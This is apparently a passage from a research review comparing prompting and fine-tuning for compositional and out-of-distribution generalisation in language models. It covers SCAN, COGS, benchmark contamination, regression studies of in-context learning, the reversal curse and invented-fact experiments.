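Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a problem into solvable parts essentially solves it. They attribute their results on SCAN to how easily its commands can be split. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, least-to-most prompting scored 62.4%, barely above the 60.9% for chain-of-thought. But when a person wrote the breakdown, the model could solve almost every problem it had failed. Breakdown prompts also transfer poorly between subjects. One written for maths problems doesn't help with a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

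SCAN may also test too little, whatever the method. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that SCAN and COGS state the composition in the input, so a model only has to parse and carry it out. On this view, solving SCAN with a prompt leaves the hardest part, finding the composition, untested. In their task, the model receives two 6-by-6 grids of digits and must find a sequence of shifts, swaps and rotations that turns one into the other. They trained seven small transformers from scratch. The largest solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out puzzles but only 55.3% of a set designed so that the moves interact. When the input included every move except the last, accuracy rose to about the level for ordinary puzzles.

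The program that calls the model also contains some of the compositional rule. COGS has sentences with up to 12 nested "that" clauses, as in "Emma said that Liam thought that…". Drozdov and colleagues' prompt extracts only the outermost clause, and their program applies the prompt repeatedly until all the clauses have been extracted, so the model never has to find all 12 in one pass.

The reply is that the model must still apply the rule to combinations it hasn't seen. Drozdov and colleagues point out that the intermediate questions are also guaranteed not to appear in the training data. They argue that if the model had memorised the answers, it would not do so much worse with ordinary prompts.

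Another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments supports this reply. The task is to join the last letters of a list of words, so "think, machine" gives "ke". The demonstrations used lists of two or three words, and the test lists had up to 12. At 12 words, code-davinci-002 scored 74.0% with least-to-most prompting, 31.8% with chain-of-thought and zero with ordinary prompts. Using eight demonstrations instead of two raised the chain-of-thought score only to 38.4%, so the advantage of least-to-most prompting isn't just due to a longer prompt. Breaking up the lists was not the obstacle, since text-davinci-002, a related model, did it perfectly for lists of up to 12 words after seeing only lists of two and three in its prompt.

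The errors on SCAN depended heavily on the model. With the same prompts, code-davinci-001 got 39% of the length split wrong, and 7 of the 20 failures that Zhou and colleagues examined included a mistake in decomposing the command. Code-davinci-002 made 13 errors in the whole test set, none of them in decomposition. In six, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around", for example repeating a step 9 times instead of 12. In the other seven, it treated "after" as "and", which reverses the order of the actions.

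Giving a model the rules doesn't always help. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that adding a library of SCAN's rules to the input of a transformer trained on SCAN made it worse on some splits and only slightly better on the length split. The paper's own system, trained on randomly generated grammars, reached 99.6%. A written rule is only useful to a model that has learned to follow rules of that kind, and code-davinci-002 must have learned to do so before it received Zhou and colleagues' prompts.

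### Fine-tuning on the intermediate steps

A fine-tuned model might do just as well if it had the intermediate steps too. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, using Google's LaMDA models on two tasks. In the parity task, the model decides whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. In the variable assignment task, it works out the final value of a variable in a short program that uses only True and False.

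A scratchpad is a written record of the steps. For the bits 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, it gives the parity so far after each bit, 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0, and the last digit is the answer. Anil and colleagues summarise their results as follows:

| Method | Familiar lengths | Longer problems | Improves with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | near-perfect | poor | no |
| Fine-tuning with scratchpads | near-perfect | poor | no |
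| Prompting | poor | poor | no |
| Prompting with scratchpads | fair | fair | yes |
| Fine-tuning with scratchpads and demonstrations in the prompt | near-perfect | near-perfect, depending on the task | yes |

Fine-tuned models without scratchpads seem to have learned a shortcut for parity. Anil and colleagues kept all strings at 30 bits and trained a model on those with 10 to 20 ones. It scored 100% within that range and no better than chance outside it. They infer that the model counts all the ones together instead of updating the parity bit by bit, so it learns nothing about counts it hasn't seen.

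Scratchpads should prevent this, because they require the model to write out each update. But when the input was longer than in training, the fine-tuned models made mistakes even in the early steps, which are the same as for a short input. They apparently hadn't learned to find the right bit in a longer string. Padding all inputs to the same length helped but didn't solve the problem.

The prompted model did much better. After a few demonstrations with three or four steps, the 128-billion-parameter LaMDA could write correct scratchpads of up to 20 steps. However, Anil and colleagues had rewritten parity as a story about people who flip or don't flip a coin, with a number and a name for each step, which makes it easier to keep one's place than in a row of digits.

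The fairest comparison is therefore on the coin story, where fine-tuning with scratchpads beat prompting overall but did worse on the longest problems. Fine-tuning on prompts that also contained demonstrations beat prompting at all lengths. On variable assignment, which the original model handled less well, adding demonstrations made little difference, and accuracy still fell as problems got longer. Anil and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can build on a model's existing ability to extrapolate, but that a skill learned through fine-tuning doesn't extend to longer problems.

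This limit depends on the training setup. Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuned models with the same accuracy on familiar lengths could differ greatly on longer ones, depending on settings such as the learning rate. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) trained transformers on versions of the same two tasks, also with scratchpads. On parity, the models extrapolated much better with a special method of encoding each token's position than with two more standard methods.

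These experiments also don't settle what would happen on SCAN. A scratchpad is one long answer to one long input, whereas least-to-most prompting gives the model a new, short command at each step. A model fine-tuned on Zhou and colleagues' breakdowns and translations, then called in the same way, would mostly receive commands of familiar length, so it might do far better than Anil and colleagues' models did.

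### Later models without a hand-written breakdown

Fu and Liu's models learned from commands and answers alone. The fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models scored low on SCAN and reached 81.1% and 82.1% on COGS, well below the 99.2% from dynamic least-to-most prompting. Reinforcement learning added at most three points.

Fu and Liu also tried a reward that supplies some of the structure by hand, giving separate credit for using the right actions and for arranging them in the right pattern. On the length split, this improved Llama's score over a simple right-or-wrong reward but lowered Qwen's from 22.7% to 21.8%. Llama's outputs then contained 98% of the required kinds of action and matched the correct pattern at 92% of positions, but most still had at least one mistake, which is enough to fail a command.

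Larger models can write their own breakdowns. In *Route-and-Reason*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) had models split 200 SCAN commands into steps and solve them in order. GPT-4o scored 68% and Llama 3 8B scored 17%. The models had some human help, because the prompts included some hand-annotated breakdowns. GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026, so its score is weak evidence about what those models can do.

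Shao and colleagues then trained a separate model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write the breakdowns. They sampled several breakdowns for each task and, where possible, kept one that led to the right answer. On 100 commands, Llama 3 8B solved 38% with Qwen's breakdowns before this training and 45–46% after it. With so few commands, the gain from training could be chance, but both scores are more than double the 17% Llama got with its own breakdowns. Much of Llama's difficulty was therefore in breaking down the commands.

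COGS is a limited test of generalisation to new structures. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, notes that only 3 of the 21 COGS test categories are structural and the other 18 are lexical. A model could fail all three and still score 86%. Even if all its errors were structural, dynamic least-to-most prompting got about 94% of the structural items right.

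SLOG keeps the COGS training set but tests 17 structural categories, including questions and relative clauses that never appear in training. Fine-tuned T5 and LLaMA models from 2023 scored about 40%, while a parser with hand-written rules for combining phrases scored 70.8%. On sentences with phrases nested five or more deep in the middle, T5 and LLaMA scored zero and the parser scored 99.5%.

Wei's own system learns its combination rules from data and scores 67.3%. It still depends on human knowledge of grammar, because Wei designed its 24 grammatical types and used explicit rules for merging them to produce the training targets. Wei grouped the test sentences in two partly solved categories by grammatical structure and found that the system got either all or none of the sentences with a given structure right. For example, it failed on relative clauses attached to the subject of the main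 verb, because the training set has modifiers only after the verb.

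## Whether the tests are out of distribution for a large model

HANS, COGS and the other tests are out of distribution relative to the adaptation data, but a large model's pretraining data may contain similar material. The contamination objection is that the pretraining data contains the test items or close copies of them. The coverage objection is that it contains so many problems of the same kind that the test requires nothing new, even if no item has leaked.

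There is little sign that leaked answers explain the scores on ANLI or MNLI. It is harder to rule out that the pretraining data covered similar examples, and small regression experiments in which researchers choose the pretraining distribution partly support this explanation. But neither leakage nor coverage alone can explain why prompting and fine-tuning the same model give different results, because both methods start from the same pretraining.

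### Leaked items in inference tests

Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark items from GPT-3's pretraining data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they measured the effect after training. For the tests below, they flagged any item that shared a run of 13 words with a pretraining document, then compared GPT-3's accuracy on flagged and unflagged items.

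| Test | Flagged items | Accuracy, flagged | Accuracy, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 | 200 of 1,000 | 40.5 | 35.9 |
| ANLI round 2 | 177 of 1,000 | 29.4 | 35.0 |
| ANLI round 3 | 196 of 1,200 | 38.3 | 40.5 |
| RTE | 21 of 277 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| BoolQ | 1,955 of 3,270 | 75.8 | 76.3 |

Across the three ANLI rounds combined, GPT-3 got 36.3% of the flagged items right and 37.4% of the others. If it had memorised the labels of the flagged items, it would have done far better on them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the flagged items might be harder, but a difference in difficulty could hardly hide the effect of memorised labels.

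The text that a test item shares with the pretraining data often doesn't include the answer. Brown and colleagues flagged more than 90% of the items in SQuAD 2.0 and DROP for overlap, but in every overlap they inspected, the pretraining data had the source passage without the question and answer. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguishes contamination of the inputs alone from contamination of the inputs together with their labels, and only the second kind lets a model recall the answer.

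ANLI's exposure is mostly milder still, because its premises are on the web but its hypotheses usually aren't. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) repeats the overlap analysis for FLAN, a model that Google fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions. Only 14 of the 1,000 items in round 1 and 21 of the 1,000 in round 2 had no overlap, too few to give a reliable score. In round 3, 718 of the 1,200 items had no overlap, and FLAN scored 45.3% on those, compared with 44.2% on the whole round.

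Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched for premises and hypotheses separately in the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the OLMo 3 models they tested. They found the premises for 72% of round 1 items and 71% of round 2 items, but only 21% of MNLI items. They found 1–4% of long hypotheses. The search could detect only verbatim copies, so it would have missed paraphrased or reformatted copies of a benchmark.

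They also checked whether exposure made models more robust. For each of four open models, they compared items whose premises they had found with the rest, measuring how much accuracy the model lost on each group when they removed or shuffled words. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a statistically reliable difference. About 4 would do so by chance, and among the 7, the model sometimes lost more accuracy on the items with found premises and sometimes less.

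The cues in MNLI's wording explain the results better than memorisation does. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their above-chance accuracy on new items written in MNLI's style (50–75%) than on new items without those cues (37–57%). None of the models could have memorised either set, so a shortcut in the benchmark can make a model robust to missing words even if it hasn't seen the items before.

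*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) found that GPT-3 models and several open models did better on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones. On classification tasks that could not have leaked, the models rarely did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. This is no longer true of inference, since all eight models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested scored at least 98% on the new MNLI-style items, although these were easier than MNLI itself.

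### Contamination depends on the corpus and the model

Other datasets have leaked much more. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports the share of each test set found in four large collections of pretraining text. RedPajama contains 67% of RTE, while the other three each contain 0.2% or less. RedPajama also contains 53% of SICK, another inference dataset, while the others each contain under 5%. None of the four contains more than about 2% of MNLI or about 1% of SNLI.

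RTE is one of the two datasets that Mosbach and colleagues used to teach OPT inference. OPT is older than RedPajama, so this leak can't have affected their results, but it could affect a repeat of the experiment on a newer model. A leak could also distort the generalisation gap, making the model look less robust than it is if only the original test has leaked, or more robust if only the shifted test has.

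Leaks can also appear years after a benchmark's release. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found almost none of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in two older corpora, but 5.5% of it in a web crawl from January 2025. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests models directly. It gives a base model (one with no training after pretraining) a few solved examples and a test question, then lets it keep writing after it has answered. Some models then write out other items from the same test set, with answers, that were not in the prompt.

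ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K this way, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 0.8%. Counting every reproduced item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks by 16.6 points and DeepSeek's by 1.5. This correction is harsh, since a model might have solved some of those items anyway. The gap between the two models shows that contamination has to be checked separately for each model. The results don't show that tests of natural language inference or compositional parsing have leaked, because none of the 20 benchmarks covers either.

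The design of the contrast sets, which gave GPT-3 its clearest lead over fine-tuned models, partly protects them against memorisation. The edits change the correct answer, so a model that had memorised the original item would be more likely to get the edited one wrong. Memorisation would raise its score only if it had seen the edited items. Gardner and colleagues published those in 2020, before OpenAI released code-davinci-002, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its pretraining data included them.

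### Familiar words in compositional tests

The coverage objection applies most clearly to COGS. Its lexical tests depend on controlling which grammatical roles each word has in training, and pretraining breaks this control. For example, "hedgehog" never appears as an object in COGS's training set, but it does in ordinary web text. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) argue in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* that pretrained models therefore look more compositional than they are.

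*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirms their finding. Replacing the controlled words with words absent from pretraining sharply reduced the accuracy of pretrained models, but models without pretraining did about as well as before, so the new words were not harder in themselves. The drop may still overstate the effect of exposure, since a pretrained network might handle any string it has never seen badly, even in a sentence that requires no generalisation.

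This criticism applies more to COGS's lexical tests than to its structural ones, and it concerns only half of the task. A model can learn from English text how "hedgehog" behaves in a sentence, but it still has to learn from the adaptation data how to write that sentence as a COGS formula.

Pretraining seems to give models something more general in addition to familiarity with words. Orhan compared a pretrained T5 with the same architecture trained from scratch, and pretraining added about 22 points on SCAN and 51 on COGS. Models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on program code, also beat those trained from scratch. Neither leaked test items nor familiarity with particular English words is likely to explain their advantage.

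Image models show a similar dependence on what training covered. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues made test sets in which the combinations were fully seen, partly unseen or fully unseen in training, and accuracy fell steadily across the three. Nobody can sort the items of a language benchmark this cleanly without knowing everything in the pretraining data, which is the main reason to study the question in small models.

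### Regression with a known pretraining distribution

In a regression experiment, a prompt is a list of pairs (x, f(x)) followed by a new x, and the model has to predict its f(x). If the pairs are (1, 2) and (4, 8) and the new input is 3, the natural answer is 6. Researchers train a small transformer from scratch on many such prompts, each with a new function f, usually drawn from a single family such as linear functions. The model can't memorise f, so it has to learn to work it out from the pairs. At test time its weights stay fixed, as in ordinary in-context learning.

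Because the researchers generate every prompt, they know exactly which functions the pretraining data covers. They can test the model on new functions from the same family or from a different one.

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, pretrained a model with 9.5 million weights on a mixture of two families of functions. Each function took a list of 20 numbers. In the dense family, all 20 affected the output, and in the sparse family only 2 did. Given 16 input-output pairs from a function in either family, the model did about as well as a model pretrained on that family alone, so it had evidently learned to recognise which family a prompt came from. A model pretrained only on sparse functions did badly on dense ones, even though both are linear.

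They then pretrained a model on straight lines and sine waves of a single input. It predicted both well but failed a small compositional test, which was to predict a weighted sum of a line and a wave. If one part dominated, the model treated the function as a pure line or wave and came close, but if both parts mattered, its predictions were erratic.

The frequencies of the pretraining waves averaged 1, and only about 100 of a billion prompts had values below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled fairly rare frequencies but broke down as they became so rare that pretraining had included hardly any.

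Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, pretrained transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions or small neural networks, then tested each on all three families. On a new family, a model's error approached that of a function from its *pretraining* family fitted to the same example pairs by gradient descent. For instance, the transformer pretrained on linear functions behaved on quadratic data like the best-fitting linear function.

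This interpretation is more convincing because the transformer pretrained on linear functions had the same spike in error at 20 examples as a linear function of 20 numbers fitted directly to the examples. With exactly 20 examples, the fitted function can match them perfectly, including the parts that no linear function should capture, and its error on new inputs rises sharply. With more examples, the error falls again.

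A transformer pretrained on all three families did about as well as the best single-family model on four new families, such as cubic functions. It seems to pick the pretraining family that best fits the examples and fit a function from it. But Yadlowsky and colleagues found erratic predictions, which show that the process does not always work this way.

This account also bears on Wei and colleagues' finding that large models could learn arbitrary labels, such as "Foo" and "Bar", from a prompt. Wang and colleagues propose that a model uses a familiar rule to find a demonstration similar to the test item, then copies its label. They pretrained small transformers to apply a linear rule and return a label that varied from prompt to prompt. With enough variety in pretraining, the models handled labels absent from pretraining. They failed when the hidden rule was quadratic instead of linear, even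 though the right labels were in the prompt. Learning a new name for a familiar category is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn a new kind of task.

### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

A natural way to describe this behaviour is Bayesian. Pretraining gives the model a prior, a set of starting probabilities over the tasks it has met. Each demonstration then raises the probability of the tasks that predict its answer well:

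P(t | d₁, …, dₖ) ∝ P(t) × P(y₁ | x₁, t) × … × P(yₖ | xₖ, t)

Here t is a task, and each demonstration dᵢ consists of an input xᵢ and its answer yᵢ. For a new input, the model averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighting each by the task's updated probability.

Take Mueller and colleagues' test in which a model turns statements into questions. Suppose pretraining has left it with two candidate tasks, "move the main auxiliary" with a prior of 0.2 and "move the first auxiliary" with a prior of 0.8. Suppose also that each task gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 and the other task's answer 0.1. (All these numbers are invented.)

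If the main auxiliary in a demonstration is also the first, the right answer has a probability of 0.9 under both the grammatical task and the shortcut, so the ratio of the grammatical task to the shortcut stays at 1 to 4. If the two auxiliaries differ, the right answer has a probability of 0.9 under the grammatical task and 0.1 under the shortcut, so the ratio becomes 9 to 4. A second such demonstration makes it 81 to 4.

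| Demonstrations | Probability of the grammatical task | Probability of the right answer where the tasks differ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 8 that fit both tasks | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 that fits only the grammatical task | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 2 that fit only the grammatical task | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Since all of Mueller and colleagues' demonstrations fit both rules, the Bayesian account implies that the models' large differences in OOD accuracy came from their priors. This would explain why a model with more code in its pretraining data could be more accurate than a larger one.

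Under this formula, coverage would also matter a great deal, because a task with a prior of exactly zero keeps a probability of zero however many demonstrations are given. The model will settle on whichever familiar task agrees with the demonstrations most often, and it will be wrong wherever that task and the true one differ.

Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified regression model whose pretraining tasks form a few clusters. Under mild assumptions, demonstrations shift weight towards the cluster with the lower error on them and towards the cluster whose inputs are more similar to the demonstration inputs. The effect of input similarity may help explain why Min and colleagues' models did worse when random sentences replaced the demonstration inputs.

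Some evidence suggests that the same selection occurs in a language model. Wang and colleagues used sentences that could be sorted by sentiment, type or location, and replaced the labels with meaningless strings such as "RqF". As they added demonstrations, the model increasingly sorted by the criterion the prompt used.

### When models go beyond their pretraining tasks

The strict Bayesian account is incomplete, because transformers sometimes succeed on tasks with a prior of zero. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used linear functions of 10 numbers, with each function defined by a vector of 10 weights. They scaled every vector to the same length, so each function corresponds to a point on a sphere. Pretraining used only functions inside a cap around one pole, and the hardest test used functions near the opposite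 pole.

Models pretrained on a narrow cap did well inside it and badly outside. Once the cap reached about 120° from the pole, error was low over the whole sphere, including the part left out of pretraining. With noisy outputs, the threshold rose to about 135°. The number of layers and the number of dimensions had little effect on the threshold.

An ideal Bayesian with the pretraining distribution as its prior could not do this, because it would give zero probability to any function outside the cap. At best, it would choose the nearest function inside. The transformers did better because they had not learned the ideal solution for their pretraining data. Above the threshold, they behaved much like ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear function, which works equally well for any weights.

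How much extrapolation this requires depends on how it is measured. In 10 dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, so pretraining left out only 6% of the functions, though all on one side. In 3 dimensions it covers 75%, and the threshold was about the same. A 45° cap covers less than 1% of the surface in 10 dimensions, and models pretrained on caps of at least that size beat the ideal Bayesian on the far side, though not by enough to solve the task.

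Goddard and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Yadlowsky and colleagues because the two groups tested different kinds of novelty. Goddard and colleagues tested functions from the far side of the sphere, which are still linear, so a method that works for all linear functions will handle them. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested a line plus a wave, which belongs to neither pretraining family. Training on diverse functions within a family can apparently teach a model the general method for that family, but there is much less evidence that it teaches methods for new families.

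Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, replace the question of whether a test is in or out of distribution with a measure of how far it departs from pretraining. They again use linear functions, with d weights. The matrix C_train describes how much the weights vary in each direction across the pretraining tasks, and C_test does the same for the test tasks. The simplest measure of misalignment they consider is

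(1/d) × tr(C_test × C_train⁻¹)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If both matrices are diagonal, this is the average, over all directions, of the test variance divided by the pretraining variance. Suppose that there are two directions and the pretraining variances are 1.6 and 0.4. If the test variances are the same, misalignment is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. If they are swapped, it is (0.25 + 4) / 2, or about 2.1. Most of the increase comes from the direction that varies a lot at test time and hardly varied in pretraining.

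Letey and colleagues derive a more exact measure of misalignment by replacing C_train⁻¹ with a matrix that also accounts for noise, prompt length and the number of pretraining tasks. They prove that in a simplified transformer this measure determines how error depends on the match between the two distributions, then test it on an ordinary two-layer transformer. Its rank correlation with error was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the simple formula and 0.39 for a general-purpose measure of matrix similarity.

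When there were few distinct pretraining tasks, however, concentrating them in fewer directions than the test used worked better than matching the test distribution exactly, because the model learned those directions well instead of learning all the test directions weakly. Adding pretraining tasks could raise the error if they were badly aligned with the test.

### From regression to language models

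The regression results only partly support the coverage objection, and several differences limit what they imply for language models. The transformers in these experiments are tiny, and every pretraining prompt is a list of examples followed by a question, whereas ordinary text contains such lists only occasionally.

The families are also sharply defined, since a function is either linear or not. Yadlowsky and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide the tasks implicit in web text into families, or what would count as halfway between two of them. They also tried to train a version of their model on tokens, as language models are trained, by sorting the numbers into buckets, but couldn't get its error to fall much.

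A language model's pretraining data is far more varied than any of these mixtures. If variety has the effect that Goddard and colleagues found, a large model might be well past the threshold for many kinds of task. No one knows how to measure the equivalent of the 120° angle for text, so the experiments neither confirm this nor rule it out.

Direct tests on language models give mixed results. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B sequences of random tokens, each followed by one of ten labels. The labels followed a linear rule applied to the model's internal vectors for those tokens. Accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, even with hundreds of examples. The model did much better when the same ten pairs repeated, so that it only had to look up an earlier answer. A small transformer trained specifically on the rule learned it, so the architecture is capable of learning the rule.

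Code-davinci-002, however, did beat chance when Wei and colleagues asked it to classify lists of numbers by a new linear rule. The two results are compatible if pretraining text contains many numerical patterns but nothing resembling a linear rule on token vectors. They may also differ only because code-davinci-002 is a stronger model. In either case, a new rule is a much easier test when the model has already seen rules of that kind.

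Brown and colleagues described a spectrum. At one end, the pretraining data contains examples just like those in the prompt, and at the other, the model learns a skill from nothing. They thought tasks would fall at different points on it, with translation surely learned in pretraining and the use of invented words probably learned from the prompt. Later evidence fits that view better than it fits either extreme.

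### What exposure can explain about the two methods

If a prompted model succeeds on HANS or PAWS because its pretraining data is broad enough to cover similar examples, its robustness would be real and useful, but it would be poor evidence that in-context learning extrapolates.

Exposure could also account for much of the difference between models with different pretraining data, such as GPT-3 and RoBERTa.

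Pretraining alone can't easily explain a difference in scores between the prompted and fine-tuned versions of one model, such as OPT 13B or PaLM 62B, because both versions start from the same pretraining. The explanation must include some difference in how the two methods use or preserve what pretraining provided.

Suppose pretraining enables a model to answer 80% of a shifted test correctly, and the model achieves that score when prompted. If fine-tuning leaves this ability intact, the fine-tuned model also scores 80%. If fine-tuning damages the ability, for instance by distorting the pretrained features, the score might fall to 65%. The 15-point difference then has two causes, because pretraining supplied the ability and fine-tuning removed part of it. Fine-tuning could also raise the score by drawing out knowledge that a prompt fails to reach.

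Unlike exposure alone, this combined explanation predicts that prompting will have its largest advantage where pretraining covered the shifted test well, and little or none where pretraining covered neither the original task nor the shifted one. The PaLM results are consistent with this, because fine-tuning did much better than prompting on formal languages that pretraining text probably contained little of. The OPT results fit less well. OPT's pretraining data must have included plenty of ordinary English sentences like those in HANS, yet the prompted 13B model was barely above chance on HANS, so a model also needs to be good enough at in-context learning to use what it learned in pretraining.

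None of the regression studies tests the prediction, because they compare models pretrained on different data and don't fine-tune any of them on a new task. A direct test would have to apply in-context learning and fine-tuning to the same language model, on a task that its pretraining data can't have covered.

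## Invented facts and invented grammars: tests kept out of pretraining data

Inventing a task is the surest way to keep it out of the pretraining data. Researchers at Google DeepMind invented facts, gave them to one model either in its prompt or by fine-tuning, and asked questions whose answers had to be inferred from them. The model usually scored higher with the facts in its prompt, in one case by almost the full range of the scale. Ghosh and colleagues invented grammars and found that fine-tuning did better than prompting in distribution and equally well out of distribution.

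Differences between the tasks can explain the differing results. Prompting helped where the model had to draw a conclusion from facts in its prompt, using kinds of inference common in ordinary text. The grammar tests did not require such inference.

### The reversal curse

The DeepMind work builds on a failure of fine-tuned models that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Reversal Curse*. They made up 30 celebrities whose training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 whose sentences put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always in the same order. After fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 on these sentences, they asked for each celebrity's description given the name, and for the name given the description. The figures are the percentages of answers that matched exactly.

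| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

(The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name.)

On the reversed questions, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training set, so training had not helped at all. Berglund and colleagues tried more data, another model family and an extra set of facts that appeared in both orders, but none of these helped. Prompt tuning also failed, and it leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, so damage to them can't be the cause. But when the statement is in the prompt, a model like GPT-4 reverses it easily.

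Their tentative explanation is that the loss trains the model to predict in only one direction. For a sentence that starts with "Daphne Barrington", the loss depends on how well the model predicts the description from the name. The update may therefore add the film to the model's representation of Barrington, but the loss gives the model no incentive to add Barrington to its representation of the film.

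The reversal curse seems to depend on the training objective, and may not affect every kind of fine-tuning. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama, which predicts strictly from left to right, scored 0% on a reversal task, while GLM, which is pretrained to fill gaps in a text, scored about 80%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reduce the curse by training on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept intact.

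### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared in-context learning (ICL) with fine-tuning on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. For ICL, they put the whole training set in the prompt, except with the largest datasets, where they used a random eighth of the documents because many repeated the same facts and very long prompts made the model worse. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on the documents for 200 to 1,000 steps. In most tests, they scored several possible answers and took the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

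With ICL, the model correctly answered nearly every reversed question about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, but after fine-tuning it got nearly every one wrong. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the fine-tuned model did far worse than chance. It always chose names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the question, so its failure was partly due to a learned tendency to complete sentences with certain names.

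In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) reduced this problem by also training the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce random names from the full list. The fine-tuned model still failed on reversed questions, even with 16 attempts at each, so the habit wasn't the whole explanation.

In-context learning (ICL) had a smaller lead over fine-tuning when the facts used nonsense words. One training statement was "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and the opposite. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that nonsense words make long prompts harder to use. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, ICL's accuracy fell significantly. Invented words keep the test facts out of pretraining data, but they also put ICL at a disadvantage, so its lead could be larger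 on new facts in ordinary words.

A third dataset had 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model had to pick the right relation between troff and yomp from six possibilities. Fine-tuning beat chance, but ICL did much better. Fine-tuning may have beaten chance because some valid conclusions resemble the training sentences closely enough that the model could find them by word association.

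The most realistic dataset has 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. It keeps real-world relations but uses invented nouns, verbs and adjectives, so dogs are "gruds", mammals are "abmes" and warm-blooded is "rony".

| Test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Gruds are a type of abmes", in other words | ICL somewhat better |
| Reversal | Abmes include gruds | ICL clearly better, fine-tuning above chance |
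| Syllogism | Gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, so gruds are rony | ICL clearly better |
| Held-out category | The same inference, when training gives only the category's parent | hard for both, ICL barely better |

Fine-tuned models answered some reversed questions correctly here because the articles included other facts that helped them infer the answer. For example, learning that eagles have wings can help a model connect eagles with birds in either direction.

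The held-out categories complicate the case for ICL. They require the same logic as the syllogisms, so some of either method's success on syllogisms probably came from other facts that pointed to the same answer. The sampling may also have contributed. If the prompt held only an eighth of the articles, it may sometimes have lacked the one fact the model needed.

Model size mattered too. In the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, ICL did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some of these tests, including syllogisms.

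### Derivatoids

Lampinen and colleagues also invented a procedure. A "derivatoid" transforms a formula a little like differentiation does, but by arbitrary rules. It turns 35ˣ into x³⁵ and sin(x) into meep(x). For a product u × v, the derivatoid is v × u + du × dv, where du and dv are the derivatoids of the two parts. So 35ˣ × sin(x) becomes

sin(x) × 35ˣ + x³⁵ × meep(x)

The examples used products of certain kinds of function, and the test used products of the same kinds in new pairings. In-context learning did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but its score hardly changed as the number of examples grew, while fine-tuning's score rose steadily.

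ICL outscored fine-tuning on this test, but both methods did about as well on new pairings as on fresh examples of the old ones. The result therefore shows that ICL needs fewer examples, but is little evidence about composition. The measure may also have concealed failures to generalise, because it gives partial credit for matching stretches of the correct formula, and half of that formula is just the input with its parts swapped.

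### Fine-tuning on the model's own inferences

Since the model can make these inferences in context, Lampinen and colleagues had it make them before fine-tuning. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. Then, with the whole training set in its prompt, the model took one document at a time and wrote out what follows from combining it with the rest. They added all this text to the fine-tuning data.

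Augmented fine-tuning did about as well as ICL on the celebrity data and often did better on the 110 categories, although the held-out categories remained hard. It also helped Flash-8B, which did less well with ICL.

The method worked better when training used one sentence at a time. In a longer document, an earlier sentence may already have stated a fact, so the model predicts the restatement easily. The loss is then small, and the repetition barely changes the weights.

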